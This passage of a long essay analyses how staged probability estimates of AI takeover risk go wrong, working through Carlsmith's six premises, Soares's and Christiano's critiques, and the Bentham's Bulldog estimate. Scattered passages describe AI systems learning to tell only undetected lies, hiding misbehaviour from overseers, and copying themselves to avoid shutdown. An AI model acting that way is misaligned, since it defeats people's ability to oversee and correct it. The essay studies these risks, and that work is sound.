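Besides his formula about the number of steps, Soares argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that if the first surprising step or two on a forecaster's list comes true, "some underlying force" has probably produced them and will make the remaining steps likelier too. He thought the later conditional probabilities should become so high that splitting those steps further could hardly lower the total. On this view, a forecaster who gives 40% near the end of a list, as Carlsmith did, may not have fully imagined a world where the earlier steps had already happened.

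### How a common cause raises the later numbers

Suppose people rely on three safeguards to keep advanced AI under control, and nobody knows whether controlling it is hard or easy. There is a 30% chance that it is hard, in which case each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing. There is a 70% chance that it is easy, in which case each has a 20% chance of failing. Nothing else links the safeguards. The chance that any particular one fails is

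30% × 90% + 70% × 20% = 41%

Multiplying 41% by itself three times gives about 7%. But the true chance that all three fail is

30% × 90% × 90% × 90% + 70% × 20% × 20% × 20% = 22.4%

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster gets the later probabilities right. The first failure is evidence that control is hard, and the second is more evidence.

| | Chance that control is hard | Chance that the next safeguard fails |
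|---|---|---|
| Before any failure | 30% | 41% |
| After one failure | 66% | 66% |
| After two failures | 90% | 83% |

Multiplying 41%, 66% and 83% gives 22%. No safeguard's failure causes another to fail, and someone who already knew how hard control was would learn nothing about the third safeguard from whether the first two failed.

A forecaster who understands all this can still adjust too little. If they move only halfway from 41% to the correct later figures, they get 54% and 62%, and a total of about 14%. Their numbers would rise at each step, and they could honestly call them conditional, but the total would still be about two-fifths too low.

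How much a common cause matters depends on how strongly it affects each step. If each safeguard had a 55% chance of failing when control is hard and 35% when it is easy, its overall chance of failing would still be 41%, but the chance of all three failing would be only 8%. So a critic has to show that a common cause has a large effect, not just that one exists. The chance of all three failing also can't exceed the chance of any one failing, so no common cause could have raised the total above 41%.

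### The drop at the disempowerment premise

Carlsmith's conditioning is visible in places, such as when he lowered the alignment premise from 40% to 35% in the version that doesn't assume strong incentives. He also raised the chance of a trillion dollars of damage in light of the earlier premises, but he didn't give the figure he started from, so readers don't know how much he raised it. An assurance from the author doesn't show the size of such an adjustment, whether the author is Carlsmith or the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who claims to have conditioned properly in reaching a later estimate of 2.6%.

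His list also includes a common cause of the later failures, the alignment premise, which plays much the same role as "control is hard" in the example. Anyone who assumes it has already allowed for much of the correlation among those failures. Some correlation remains, because "much harder" covers everything from an expensive engineering problem to one that nobody can solve in time. A trillion dollars of damage by misaligned systems would suggest that the problem was towards the worse end of that range.

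After the alignment premise, Carlsmith gives 65% for the damage and then 40% for total disempowerment. This drop doesn't prove an error, though it looks suspicious next to the safeguards example, where the probabilities kept rising. Suppose the third safeguard is much stronger than the other two, with a 50% chance of failing if control is hard and 2% if it is easy. Its overall chance of failing is 16%, which rises to 45% after the other two have failed. The correct series is then 41%, 66%, 45%, which falls at the end even though conditioning has almost tripled the last number.

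Disempowering humanity is a harder step than doing a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith cites estimates of about $770 billion for Chernobyl and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone, and neither came close to ending human control of the world. The 40% also can't be a stand-alone probability, since he plainly didn't think humanity had a 40% chance of losing all its power by 2070. He had therefore conditioned to some extent, and the dispute is over whether he should have gone further.

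One reason to think so comes from Carlsmith's own account of warning shots. His hope of avoiding disempowerment at this stage rests largely on how people would respond to the damage. But the damage premise can be true only if people have already failed to respond adequately to earlier, smaller failures. Carlsmith gives several reasons why that might happen. Developers might correct a system's behaviour without correcting its objectives, for instance by penalising lies in a way that teaches it to tell only the lies they won't detect. More capable systems might stop misbehaving where people could see it, so the problem would seem solved. Less cautious developers might know about the danger and carry on. Damage of more than a trillion dollars would not by itself remove any of these problems.

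A big enough disaster might still get a response that smaller ones didn't. Carlsmith asked Soares to imagine an AI that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a bioweapon, but kills 50 million people before humans regain control, perhaps by switching off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. Carlsmith could readily imagine research bans after that, and countries threatening to bomb one another's large computing clusters. Soares pointed to Covid-19, which he called a 10-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics. He predicted that it wouldn't even lead to a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous and whose benefits he thought were very dubious. Carlsmith found the example "fairly compelling", but he also thought the reactions to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were instructive.

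These examples suggest that the response to a disaster is hard to predict from its size. So if people had ignored earlier warnings from AI, we should be less confident that they would act on a larger one, though they still might. I think this is a good reason for a number above 40%, but not for any particular number.

### Carlsmith's concession

Soares granted that the 50-million-death scenario might change people's minds, but he didn't expect to see it, because he thought few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. In his view, a mind's abilities may change abruptly as the quality of its thinking improves. For example, he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. Similarly, he thought AI developers might go from fairly harmless systems to ones that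 could take over the world "in a weekend".

Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to points like this. He had been thinking about revising his probability for the disempowerment premise to reflect a greater correlation between worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment. He came close to admitting that he had under-conditioned at that step, although he didn't commit to a new number.

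With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, raising the disempowerment premise from 40% to 60% would bring the total to 7.7%, and raising it to 80% would bring the total to 10.3%. Soares's figure for that premise, 95%, would bring it to 12.2%. A large enough revision to this premise alone could therefore explain why Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in 2022.

However, he might not have been able to leave the other numbers unchanged. His 65% for the damage premise consists of a 26% chance of damage that ends in disempowerment and a 39% chance of damage that people contain. If Soares is right that few systems fall between harmless and unstoppable, most of that 39% has to go somewhere else:

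| What happens instead of contained damage | Damage premise | Disempowerment premise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems take over | 65% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Half take over, and people stop half before they do major damage | 45.5% | 100% | 9.0% |
| People stop them all before they do major damage | 26% | 100% | 5.1% |

The correlation between damage and disempowerment is perfect in every row, yet the total in the last row hasn't changed. Soares also needs to claim that the systems Carlsmith expected people to contain would mostly win. He believes this, but it is a claim about AI and can't follow from the correlation alone.

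Haydn Belfield criticized Carlsmith from the opposite direction, writing in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that he hadn't argued enough for the disempowerment premise. After reading the relevant part of the report, Belfield still didn't have a sense of how the power-seeking would scale up, disempower everyone and become permanent. Carlsmith broadly agreed that he should say more. He hadn't given optimists or pessimists much reason to accept his 40% estimate.

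### Making the common cause a premise

Carlsmith thought the steps should match an argument's true conjunctiveness, so if several steps share a common cause, a good formulation should make that cause a premise. For example, if Trump's chances of winning the nomination depended on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should directly estimate the probability that he was one. The forecaster would also have to add the chance that Trump would win without being one.

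The sum for the three safeguards starts with the 30% chance that control is hard. In that case, each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, however many have already failed, so the forecaster no longer has to imagine a series of surprises and guess how they would change one's mind. The hard case contributes 21.9 of the 22.4 percentage points, so even someone who forgot the easy case would get close to the right answer. That won't be true of every common cause, which is why Carlsmith insisted on counting the other cases too.

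When Soares pressed him, he named three possible common causes for his premises: a fast or concentrated take-off, "general civilizational incompetence", and "Eliezer [Yudkowsky] is right about stuff in general".

A take-off is the transition from AI somewhat more advanced than today's to AI that is much more powerful and dangerous. Carlsmith calls it fast if it happens very quickly, and concentrated if it leaves one actor, possibly an AI system, with far more powerful AI than anyone else. He deliberately assumes neither. A fast take-off would give people less time to learn from failures and would turn a short lead into a larger advantage, so it could make serious damage and disempowerment more likely. It could also make it harder to align AI in time.

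Some invented numbers give an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance of a fast take-off, and the premises have these probabilities:

| | Fast take-off | Slower take-off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment premise | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Damage premise | 85% | 55% | 65% |
| Disempowerment premise | 70% | 25% | 40% |

The averages match Carlsmith's numbers. If he had multiplied the averages and ignored the connection, correcting the mistake would raise his total from 5.1% to 7.2%. But he considered take-off speed when he set the probability of the disempowerment premise, so he may have partly allowed for the connection already.

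Civilizational incompetence could make people deploy unsafe systems, ignore the warnings and then fail to contain the damage. On LessWrong, a commenter named Daniel raised a similar worry about *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Carlsmith's numbers implied roughly a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe even if APS systems were feasible and people had strong incentives to build them. Daniel found it hard to be that confident when the world so often fails to solve simple, obvious problems with known solutions. He asked whether the same kind of argument would have put the chance of nuclear war over the past century at about 10%, when the history of close calls suggests it was higher and people were lucky.

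Carlsmith saw less reason to connect some of the other variables. The ease of alignment seemed to him to have little direct connection to how soon advanced AI arrives or how well civilization responds to the problem. Any further connection would have to come from what a forecaster learns about whom to trust. If Yudkowsky turned out to be right about several of these questions, that would be a reason to believe him about the others. Carlsmith applied the same reasoning to his prediction about the lottery, the lightning and the shark. Someone who won the lottery just before New Year's Day should start to suspect that whoever made the prediction had some strange foresight.

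Soares similarly argued that the future usually surprises people, so if it follows the first stages on someone's list, whatever process produced the list was "probably onto something". How strongly this applies to Carlsmith's premises depends on whether people who reject the pessimists' view would have predicted the same stages. Many of them also expect APS systems to be feasible and useful, so if the first two premises came true, that would be little evidence of who was right. If alignment also proved hard and misaligned systems did a trillion dollars of damage, that would be much stronger evidence for the pessimists.

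This matters for the discount Carlsmith applied because he distrusted the overall story. Most of that distrust should have disappeared by the disempowerment premise, since the four earlier premises would already have proved true. He doesn't say where he applied the discount, but if he spread it evenly over all six premises, he didn't condition the later ones enough on the earlier ones.

Carlsmith also sketched a two-step argument for Soares, whose steps are to estimate the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and then the probability that MIRI is right about the danger if it arrives. He didn't supply numbers, but the same approach can be used to check his original estimate. Soares's three-premise figures imply a 90% chance of catastrophe if APS systems become feasible by 2070, while Carlsmith's six premises imply 7.9%. That 7.9% is consistent with at most about a 9% chance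 that Soares is right, even assuming there is no danger if he is wrong. Using Carlsmith's figure for feasibility, someone who gives Soares a 20% chance of being right should put the total probability of catastrophe at 11.7% or more before considering any of the later premises.

### Christiano's comment

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the clearest statement of when to look for a common cause, in a May 2021 comment in the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He was replying to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who had argued that a 5% probability of disaster is just as confident a prediction as 95%. Christiano disagreed because most events as specific as an AI takeover never happen. He thought the only reason to take this one seriously was a special argument for it, so one has to ask how likely that argument is to be right. He considered it "a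 brittle and conjunctive thing", since it requires that people be able to build such an AI by the relevant date, that they decide to build it, and that the AI decide to disempower them even though they have an obvious incentive to prevent that.

But Christiano allowed that there might be another argument that "explains in one stroke" why several of these things would happen, and said that people should then discuss that argument instead. He thought staged estimates go wrong when people are competently trying to make a project succeed, because most of the uncertainty is then about how hard and how effectively they are trying, which affects every step. A forecaster who overlooks this will repeatedly underestimate the chance of success. He also warned that steps that really are likely should get high probabilities, such as there being a strong incentive to build powerful AI. Even so, he thought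 the typical view among MIRI's staff was overconfident on many of these points.

I think his account of common causes fits the later premises on Carlsmith's list better than the earlier ones. A capable AI that wants power would be competently trying to get it, and the damage and the disempowerment would both be stages of that effort. But nobody is trying to make alignment hard, and a planning AI can't help bring about the conditions for its own invention.

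Better conditioning of the premises after the alignment premise could have raised Carlsmith's total to at most 20.8%, which is what he would have got if he had been certain of all of them. Soares's off-the-cuff numbers for the same six premises give 69%, about 13 times Carlsmith's 5.1%. Their disagreements over the first three premises and over the last three each account for a factor of about 3.7.

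## Other routes to catastrophe, and what survival requires

If an AI catastrophe requires all six of Carlsmith's premises to be true, one false premise is enough to prevent it. But if there are other routes to catastrophe, a false premise may only change how it happens. Yudkowsky criticized the neglect of such routes as part of his charge.

### The size of what the premises leave out

Carlsmith had already conceded the point, adding a percentage point or two for cases such as accidental deployment or APS systems built out of curiosity. In his replies to Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he explained why he didn't think his premises missed much.

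Carlsmith considered the last three premises part of basically any story in which AI takes power and ruins the future. AI systems could hardly disempower everyone without doing a trillion dollars of damage. Feasibility also seemed close to essential, because the usual reason to expect power-seeking applies to systems that plan and understand what power would get them. That left catastrophes in worlds where the incentives to build APS systems are too weak, or where alignment is easy "but we mess up anyway". He didn't feel that these made up anywhere near half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

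Even half would only double his estimate. If a share s of the risk lies outside the six premises, then

total risk = 5.1% / (1 − s)

If a quarter of the risk lies outside the premises, the total is 6.8%, and if half does, it is 10.3%. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two, which implies that roughly 16% to 28% of the risk lies outside. Getting from his six numbers to Soares's 77% by this means alone would require a share of about 93%, and neither man suggested one close to that.

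Any takeover risk that Carlsmith's estimate misses has to come from worlds where one of his first three premises is false, because a takeover more or less guarantees the last three.

| The world by 2070, on Carlsmith's numbers | Chance |
|---|---|
| APS systems aren't feasible | 35% |
| They are feasible, but nobody has strong incentives to build them | 13% |
| There are strong incentives, but alignment isn't much harder than the alternative | 31.2% |
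| The first three premises are all true | 20.8% |

His later numbers give a 24.7% chance of catastrophe in the last of these worlds. The other three would need an average chance of 6.5% for the total to double, which is high for a world with no APS systems. The three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix already covers the curiosity case, because it leaves out the incentives premise, and his figures there imply that this case adds only about 0.4 of a percentage point.

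The third row could add the most to the estimate. If people bungled an easy alignment problem badly enough to cause a catastrophe in one such world out of ten, that would add three percentage points. Soares thought something close to this was likely. He expected alignment to be hard enough that nobody would manage it between the time the first team has a sufficiently capable system and the time someone deploys one, but not "a feat of herculean difficulty". Part of the argument over omitted routes is therefore about how to read the alignment premise. If the safe version takes two more years of work and a rival is one year behind, one reader might say that alignment is "much harder" and count the resulting catastrophe inside the premises, while another might disagree and count it as an omitted route.

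The requirement that a misaligned system look attractive to deploy can also be read broadly. Soares expected developers to feel forced to deploy. In one of his examples, a government already has a copy of the code and is using it recklessly, so the team that wrote it decides that deploying unsafely itself is less risky. Carlsmith found this "pretty imaginable", but he had already allowed for developers who knowingly deploy dangerous systems under competitive pressure, so his 40% estimate already covers at least some of these cases.

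Carlsmith's question covers only part of the total risk from AI. Eli Lifland's six estimates for that question gave 30%, but he put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%.

### What Soares thought leaked through

Soares said his true estimate was higher than the products of his stage probabilities, partly because of "leakage" into scenarios that Carlsmith's wording excludes. When Carlsmith asked for examples, Soares mostly had in mind accidental deployment, which was already on Carlsmith's list. Soares also added a general category of "weird and surprising violations" of some clause. He didn't say how much probability either deserved.

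Other routes to catastrophe can't have added much to his own total. His three numbers leave a 23% chance of survival, with 15 points from worlds where APS systems don't arrive by 2070 and only about eight from worlds where they do. Even if other routes led to catastrophe in all the latter worlds, his estimate would rise only from 77% to 85%, so his wide disagreement with Carlsmith had other causes.

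The surprises are harder to dismiss than the named routes, because nobody can list them. Any precise set of premises will exclude some catastrophes on a technicality. But surprises can also save people, so a forecaster who raises the risk estimate to allow for unforeseen disasters should also consider unforeseen rescues. According to Rob Bensinger's summary of the exchange, most of Soares's hope for the future rested on something he hadn't thought of happening.

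### Survival as the outcome with requirements

Soares objected more broadly to the format because he worried that the answer depended on which outcome's requirements were listed. Carlsmith had listed the requirements for catastrophe, but Soares thought survival was the outcome with many requirements.

Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument in terms of survival, but it keeps the structure Soares objected to, because it lists escapes and any one of them is enough. Someone who gives each of six escapes a 50% chance will conclude that people have a 63 in 64 chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the same 1 in 64 risk as before. With three escapes, the chance is 7 in 8. Soares was therefore not reassured when a 5% chance of catastrophe was restated as a 95% chance of avoiding it. Carlsmith replied that he had mainly wanted to counter a different bias, the feeling that it is virtuous to be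 sceptical and give low probabilities to whatever claim is being considered.

Soares wanted him to write down a list of things that must all go right. He gave an example with three requirements for humanity to reach 2070 alive, and attached the kind of numbers that a cautious person might choose:

- at least 20 years to prepare (50%)
- a fairly easy technical problem (75%)
- a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%)

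The product is a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that these weren't his numbers. He was showing that the same habit of choosing moderate probabilities makes catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's format and likely in this one. Three steps at 50% each give a 12.5% risk if catastrophe requires all three, and an 87.5% risk if survival requires all three. He argued that a forecaster has to reconcile the two lists, and that checking a list against its own mirror image doesn't do that.

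Carlsmith found the example helpful, but he thought the result would depend mainly on whether survival requires all three things, and the probability that it does "pretty clearly shouldn't be 100%". For example, people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy problem.

This is the same complaint that critics make about his own premises. A product of requirements for survival is a lower bound on survival, just as a product of requirements for catastrophe is a lower bound on catastrophe. Suppose that people are certain to survive if they have all three things. The total then depends on how they fare in the other 77.5% of cases:

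| Chance of surviving without all three | Total chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 80% | 84.5% |
| 93.5% | 95% |

Someone could accept every number in Soares's example and still agree with Carlsmith if they thought humanity would almost always survive even when not all three conditions were met. To agree with Soares, they would have to think it almost never would. The three probabilities give very little help in deciding who is right.

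Many of the cases in dispute are near misses, in which humanity meets exactly two of the three requirements. If the requirements are independent, the chance of a near miss is 45%. Half of that comes from worlds where the problem is fairly easy and the researchers are good but have less than 20 years. If people survived half of the near misses and none of the worse cases, their total chance of survival would be 45%, twice the product of the three probabilities.

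A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum turned Soares's example into a disjunctive argument for doom, in which too little time, a hard problem or a poor research culture would each be enough. The commenter pointed out that this argument requires a shortage of time to make catastrophe highly likely even if the problem is easy and the right people are working on it, and requires something similar for each of the other two conditions. Each of these claims needs its own argument with several premises, so a disjunctive case for catastrophe can contain many conjunctions.

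Carlsmith also wasn't sure what it would mean to give a probability to "you need all three". It seemed to require assigning a probability to what one's own probability of doom should be in some other situation, and he disliked stacking probabilities. He preferred to build the argument around common causes of his premises and hoped to do more work on that.

### The 2022 list

The following year Soares gave a much longer list in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), posted under his forum name, So8res. He argued that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that survival is the narrow target. He was responding to people who kept telling him that he seemed to think catastrophe required an unlikely series of events. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI, excluding misuse, above 90% "in our lifetimes".

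Some of his requirements concern the state of the world. An early, alignable AGI must be usable in some way to stop anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know of this way and accept it. That organisation needs enough time, which probably means either a lead of several years or rivals who are careful and friendly. Governments must not prevent the plan from working through clumsy intervention.

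Other conditions concern the research. Alignment researchers must be central to how the AGI gets built, must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and must do much of the work before they have a real AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying misaligned systems while they finish. Within the organisation, managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, staff who notice warning signs must have the standing to be heard, and nobody may leak the technology or leave with it.

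Soares called this a toy model, and he didn't give the items probabilities or multiply anything. He also admitted that some of them trade off, so that a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team. He allowed that humanity might avoid the problem altogether, perhaps by first learning to run detailed copies of human brains on computers. The chance of avoiding it would set a minimum for the chance of survival.

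These admissions mean that the items aren't strict requirements. A list of twenty helpful conditions is much less alarming than a list of twenty essential ones, and the post doesn't specify which of its items are essential. One commenter thought the post also left out several ways for things to go well, including a warning shot that sets off a huge effort, a slow take-off, and AGI being further away than people at MIRI believed.

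Another commenter, titotal, objected that Soares had treated one premise of his own argument as nearly certain without stating it, namely that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Bensinger replied with reasons to think human intelligence would be easy to beat. He wrote that evolution never selected human brains for science, and that most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. AlphaGo Zero needed about 72 hours of practice against itself to surpass what people had learned about Go in 2,500 years. He granted that success at Go doesn't prove the same thing about science.

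MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives a disjunctive argument for the missing premise. It argues that an AGI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans because it might have many different advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, any of which would be enough. If that is right, it answers much of titotal's objection, since a sceptic would have to explain why none of the advantages would suffice. But it makes only one step of the larger argument more likely. An AI that outperforms everyone at science would still have to be misaligned and get the chance to act before it could cause a catastrophe.

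### Lifland's lasting safety

Lifland raised a related worry in his review of Carlsmith's report. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players think about "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. The final win condition for AI would be a state in which the chance of anyone creating a disastrous misaligned system was close to zero. He also suggested an intermediate one, in which the major developers agree to slow down, use safer systems to watch for dangerous ones, and do a great deal of alignment research in the meantime.

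Carlsmith's premises describe how a catastrophe would happen, so a reader tends to picture one particular AI system and wonder whether it would take over. Lifland thought this made it hard to keep the number of developers in mind. Safety requires *every* developer, including careless and future ones, to refrain from deploying a system that would disempower humanity. If that is hard to achieve, very high probabilities may be right for some of the premises, and people will be reluctant to assign them.

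Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance of releasing such a system. If their risks are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. If their risks all depend on one shared fact, such as whether a standard training method works, the chance could be as low as 5%. A reader who considers only one developer would estimate 5% in both cases.

Lifland granted that the framing "should technically be fine". Carlsmith's wording covers everyone, because the damage premise concerns the total harm done by "some" deployed systems. The complaint is about how readers use the premises, and nobody has measured that or the rest of the charge about human forecasters.

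Carlsmith replied that asking about the probability of a good future would bring in too many other issues, including misuse, non-AI disasters and merely mediocre futures. But he agreed it was important to ask whether the world would reach a state where no one deploys systems that disempower humanity, and said the report could have emphasized this more. Lifland answered that a state can be stable without being ideal, so one can ask only which states would prevent an obvious catastrophe.

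A scenario from Carlsmith's report shows the difference. A misaligned AI might make so many copies of itself that people could remove them only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer, and people might decide to share power with it instead. Carlsmith thought the situation would probably be dire by then, and he doubted that the arrangement would last, since the AI would still have reasons to want more power. Yet if it held until 2070, it would count under his premises as a catastrophe avoided. That is correct for a forecast with a deadline, but it wouldn't mean that humanity was safe. Part of Lifland's objection therefore concerns a different question, whether humanity ever becomes secure, and a low probability that it does wouldn't show that Carlsmith's 5% was wrong.

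### Two dozen things on the first try

A list of everything that must go right is also a list of stages, so a critic can accuse people who allege the multiple-stage fallacy of committing it themselves. Zack Davis did this in a fictional dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the more hopeful Simplicia.

Doomimir and Simplicia are arguing about the "first critical try", the first time that people depend on the alignment of an AI strong enough to kill them. Developers can correct a system that misbehaves only before then. Doomimir thinks this is fatal whether the change takes a day or a decade. Simplicia points out that engineers can build machines on land that work in an aeroplane or a submarine, and hopes that thoroughly tested behaviour will carry over in the same way. Doomimir replies that if two dozen things change, and people anticipate three-quarters of them, some of their solutions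 will still fail the first time, and they will have no solutions for the changes they missed.

Simplicia asks whether that isn't the multiple-stage fallacy. Imagine that some claim has a true probability of 90%, and someone who wants it to look unlikely splits it into 24 parts. If people give each part 95% and treat the parts as independent, they get

0.95^24 = 29%

To get back to 90%, they would have to give each part about 99.6%, which looks outrageously confident. Simplicia takes this as a sign that the parts aren't really independent and that the split was bad. She says someone could have used the same method to "prove" that AI would never make pictures people enjoy, since a model would have to get hands, birds, composition and pleasing colours right without a person to fix each one. Such models exist because those problems aren't independent, and a network that learns to solve some of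 them tends to solve others.

Doomimir agrees only that it is a stupid question. Simplicia still wants to know the answer, and Davis leaves it there.

One reader objected to her example, pointing out that early image generators were terrible and that developers could improve them gradually because a bad picture does no harm. The objection shows that we can't infer from the history of image models how often a complicated system works when it has only one chance, but it doesn't show that two dozen changes are two dozen separate chances to fail.

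Another reader suggested looking at how developers deal with smaller problems. Each time a team fixes a problem only after it occurs, we should become less confident that it will prevent the next one. We should be more confident in a team that has prevented its earlier problems. The later probabilities on the list should depend on this evidence of whether anyone is good at preventing problems, rather than on how many problems there are.

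A third response is that there may be no single critical moment. How dangerous a misaligned AI is depends on the defences around it as well as its abilities, so better control methods could keep raising the level of ability at which a failure would be lethal, and the critical try might never come. The reader who proposed this thought such control might be as hard to achieve as alignment if AI development continued without a pause. But Doomimir's two dozen items don't include this route to survival.

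Soares had already considered the accusation in his 2022 post. He imagined someone telling him that he was guilty of "the dual fallacy", multiplying the chances that several things go right when they are correlated. He agreed that they were correlated, chiefly through how competent humanity is, so solving one of the problems would be evidence that people could solve the others. He wrote that adding problems to the list could therefore never push his estimate of survival below the chance that he was wrong about human competence.

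To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity is very competent at this, in which case it has a 99.6% chance of solving each of 24 problems. Otherwise it has an 80% chance of solving each. On average it has about an 84% chance with any one problem, and multiplying 84% by itself 24 times gives a 1.5% chance of solving them all. The true chance is 18%, almost all of it from the competent case. Splitting the problems further would shrink the naive product without changing the true chance.

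Soares's estimate of survival is low because he thinks great competence is unlikely, not necessarily because his list is long. His main evidence is the response to Covid-19, when, by his account, the US government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He also wrote that most alignment research didn't seem to be trying to solve the problems he considered lethal. The only thing he knew of that could undermine his argument was humanity rapidly becoming "much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else".

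This is a clear answer to the charge of multiplying, but it depends heavily on one variable. In his replies to Soares's comments, Carlsmith pointed out that some kinds of incompetence might help. People are suspicious of strange new technology, react very strongly to small accidents involving nuclear power or self-driving cars, and sometimes overregulate. A society like that might handle a pandemic badly and still be slow to hand power to AI. If so, failures elsewhere are weaker evidence of failure on AI than Soares supposed.

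### How a list of routes can inflate a risk

Correlation between the items on a list makes it more likely that they all happen and less likely that at least one does. For the three safeguards that each had a 41% chance of failing, assuming independence underestimates the chance that all three fail. It also overestimates the chance that at least one fails, giving 79% when the true figure is 64%. Someone who thinks any one failure would be disastrous will therefore overestimate the danger by assuming independence, the same mistake that leads others to underestimate it.

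Middling probabilities can also distort an estimate by inflating the total when the chances of separate routes to disaster are added. If a disaster can happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1% chance, the total is 10%. Someone who finds 1% too dismissive and assigns 5% to each will get 50%. The forum post that described this as a reverse multiple-stage fallacy noted that people seldom do the sum openly. They more often say that the case for something "is disjunctive" and leave the listener to imagine a large total. The post added that not all disjunctive arguments make this error, which requires overestimating the parts.

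Routes to catastrophe can also be less independent than they look. Soares thought an AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity through unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds or physics that people haven't discovered. When Carlsmith tried to think such stories through, he found that they relied mostly on nanotechnology and biotechnology, especially in combination with nearly unlimited hacking. Without those two technologies, he found it harder to tell stories about persuasion, economic power or seizing ordinary weapons. He allowed that the biggest category might be things no one can think of yet. But if most of the named routes depend on the same few abilities, naming more of them adds little to the probability of disaster, because each new route adds only the chance that disaster comes that way and would not have come by any of the others.

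Each route also has its own steps. Yudkowsky originally called the multiple-stage fallacy the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", after the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. Readers of a list of vivid routes to disaster are prone to the conjunction fallacy, because each story seems plausible while they are picturing it. A critic who says that Carlsmith's six premises leave out important routes has to estimate the probability of each one, taking the same care over its steps that the critic demands of Carlsmith.

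## The 2.6% estimate by Bentham's Bulldog and the reply from MIRI

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone uses something like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans. Matthew Adelstein, who writes a philosophy blog under the name Bentham's Bulldog, had published a critical review of the book by January 2026. He split the path to catastrophe into five steps and estimated a 2.6% chance that it would happen. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, accusing Adelstein of the multiple-stage fallacy.

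### The five steps

Adelstein gave his numbers as chances of avoiding catastrophe, such as a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. The table converts each one into the chance of the next step towards catastrophe, assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People build superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% |
| 2. Default training doesn't align them | 30% | 27% |
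| 3. Better alignment methods fail too | 30% | 8.1% |
| 4. People don't shut the AI down after a near miss | 40% | 3.2% |
| 5. The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

The three middle steps together reduce the estimate by a factor of about 28, and the other two have little effect. Adelstein first gave the last step 70%, then raised it to 80% after learning that an advanced model could probably run on a personal computer. This change raised the final estimate by only a third of a percentage point.

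His estimate is about half of Carlsmith's original 5%, even though Carlsmith counted only catastrophes before 2070. When Harms asked about the time frame, Adelstein said he meant any point up to the very distant future. Harms thought this made Adelstein more confident of a good outcome than the average expert. A commenter answered that the median expert in a large survey had said 5%, which isn't very different, and expert forecasters less than 1%.

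Adelstein called a 2.6% risk insanely high, and thought a misaligned superintelligence was much more likely than a car accident to kill his readers. He wrote that he was "a rosy optimist" by the standards of people who had looked into the topic. Harms praised him for taking the number so seriously.

Soares's formula assumes that people hedge at about 50% on every step, which gives 3.1% for five steps. Adelstein's 2.6% is close to that, but he didn't assign 50% to any step and he argued for each number separately, so the match is weak evidence that the five-step format produced his answer.

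### His defence in advance

Adelstein answered the charge in the review. He agreed that staged estimates can be too low, but wrote that people also err in the other direction when they forget to multiply the many probabilities an argument depends on. He didn't think he was committing the fallacy, because he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He contrasted his list with Silver's forecast for Trump. A candidate who has passed the first three stages will very likely pass the rest, but Adelstein thought a world with misaligned agents and no warning shots could still survive.

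He also used the arithmetic against Yudkowsky and Soares. Someone who gives each of the five steps 90% gets a total of only 59%, and at 80% each the total is about a third. Near-certainty about the total therefore requires very high confidence in every step. But this counts against the pessimists only if the probability of each step should be no higher than about 90%. With 99% at every step, the total is 95%. Harms guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance of catastrophe at about 99% if someone built a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment, though Yudkowsky avoids giving such figures. To defend a number like that, one has to explain why each remaining way to avoid catastrophe is almost certain to fail.

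### A 1% risk every year

Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that Adelstein wasn't committing the most obvious errors. But he didn't think it was enough to say one has conditioned on the earlier steps, and he thought Adelstein's reasoning had all three problems on Yudkowsky's list.

Harms began with Adelstein's remark that taking "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out, not by its details. Harms objected that a forecaster who has reached the fourth or fifth step is imagining a very specific world and can't ignore everything specific about it.

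His example splits the next hundred years into a hundred stages. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity must survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who reaches 2093, knows nothing in particular about that year and gives survival a modest-sounding 99% will do the same for every other year. The chance of catastrophe is then

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

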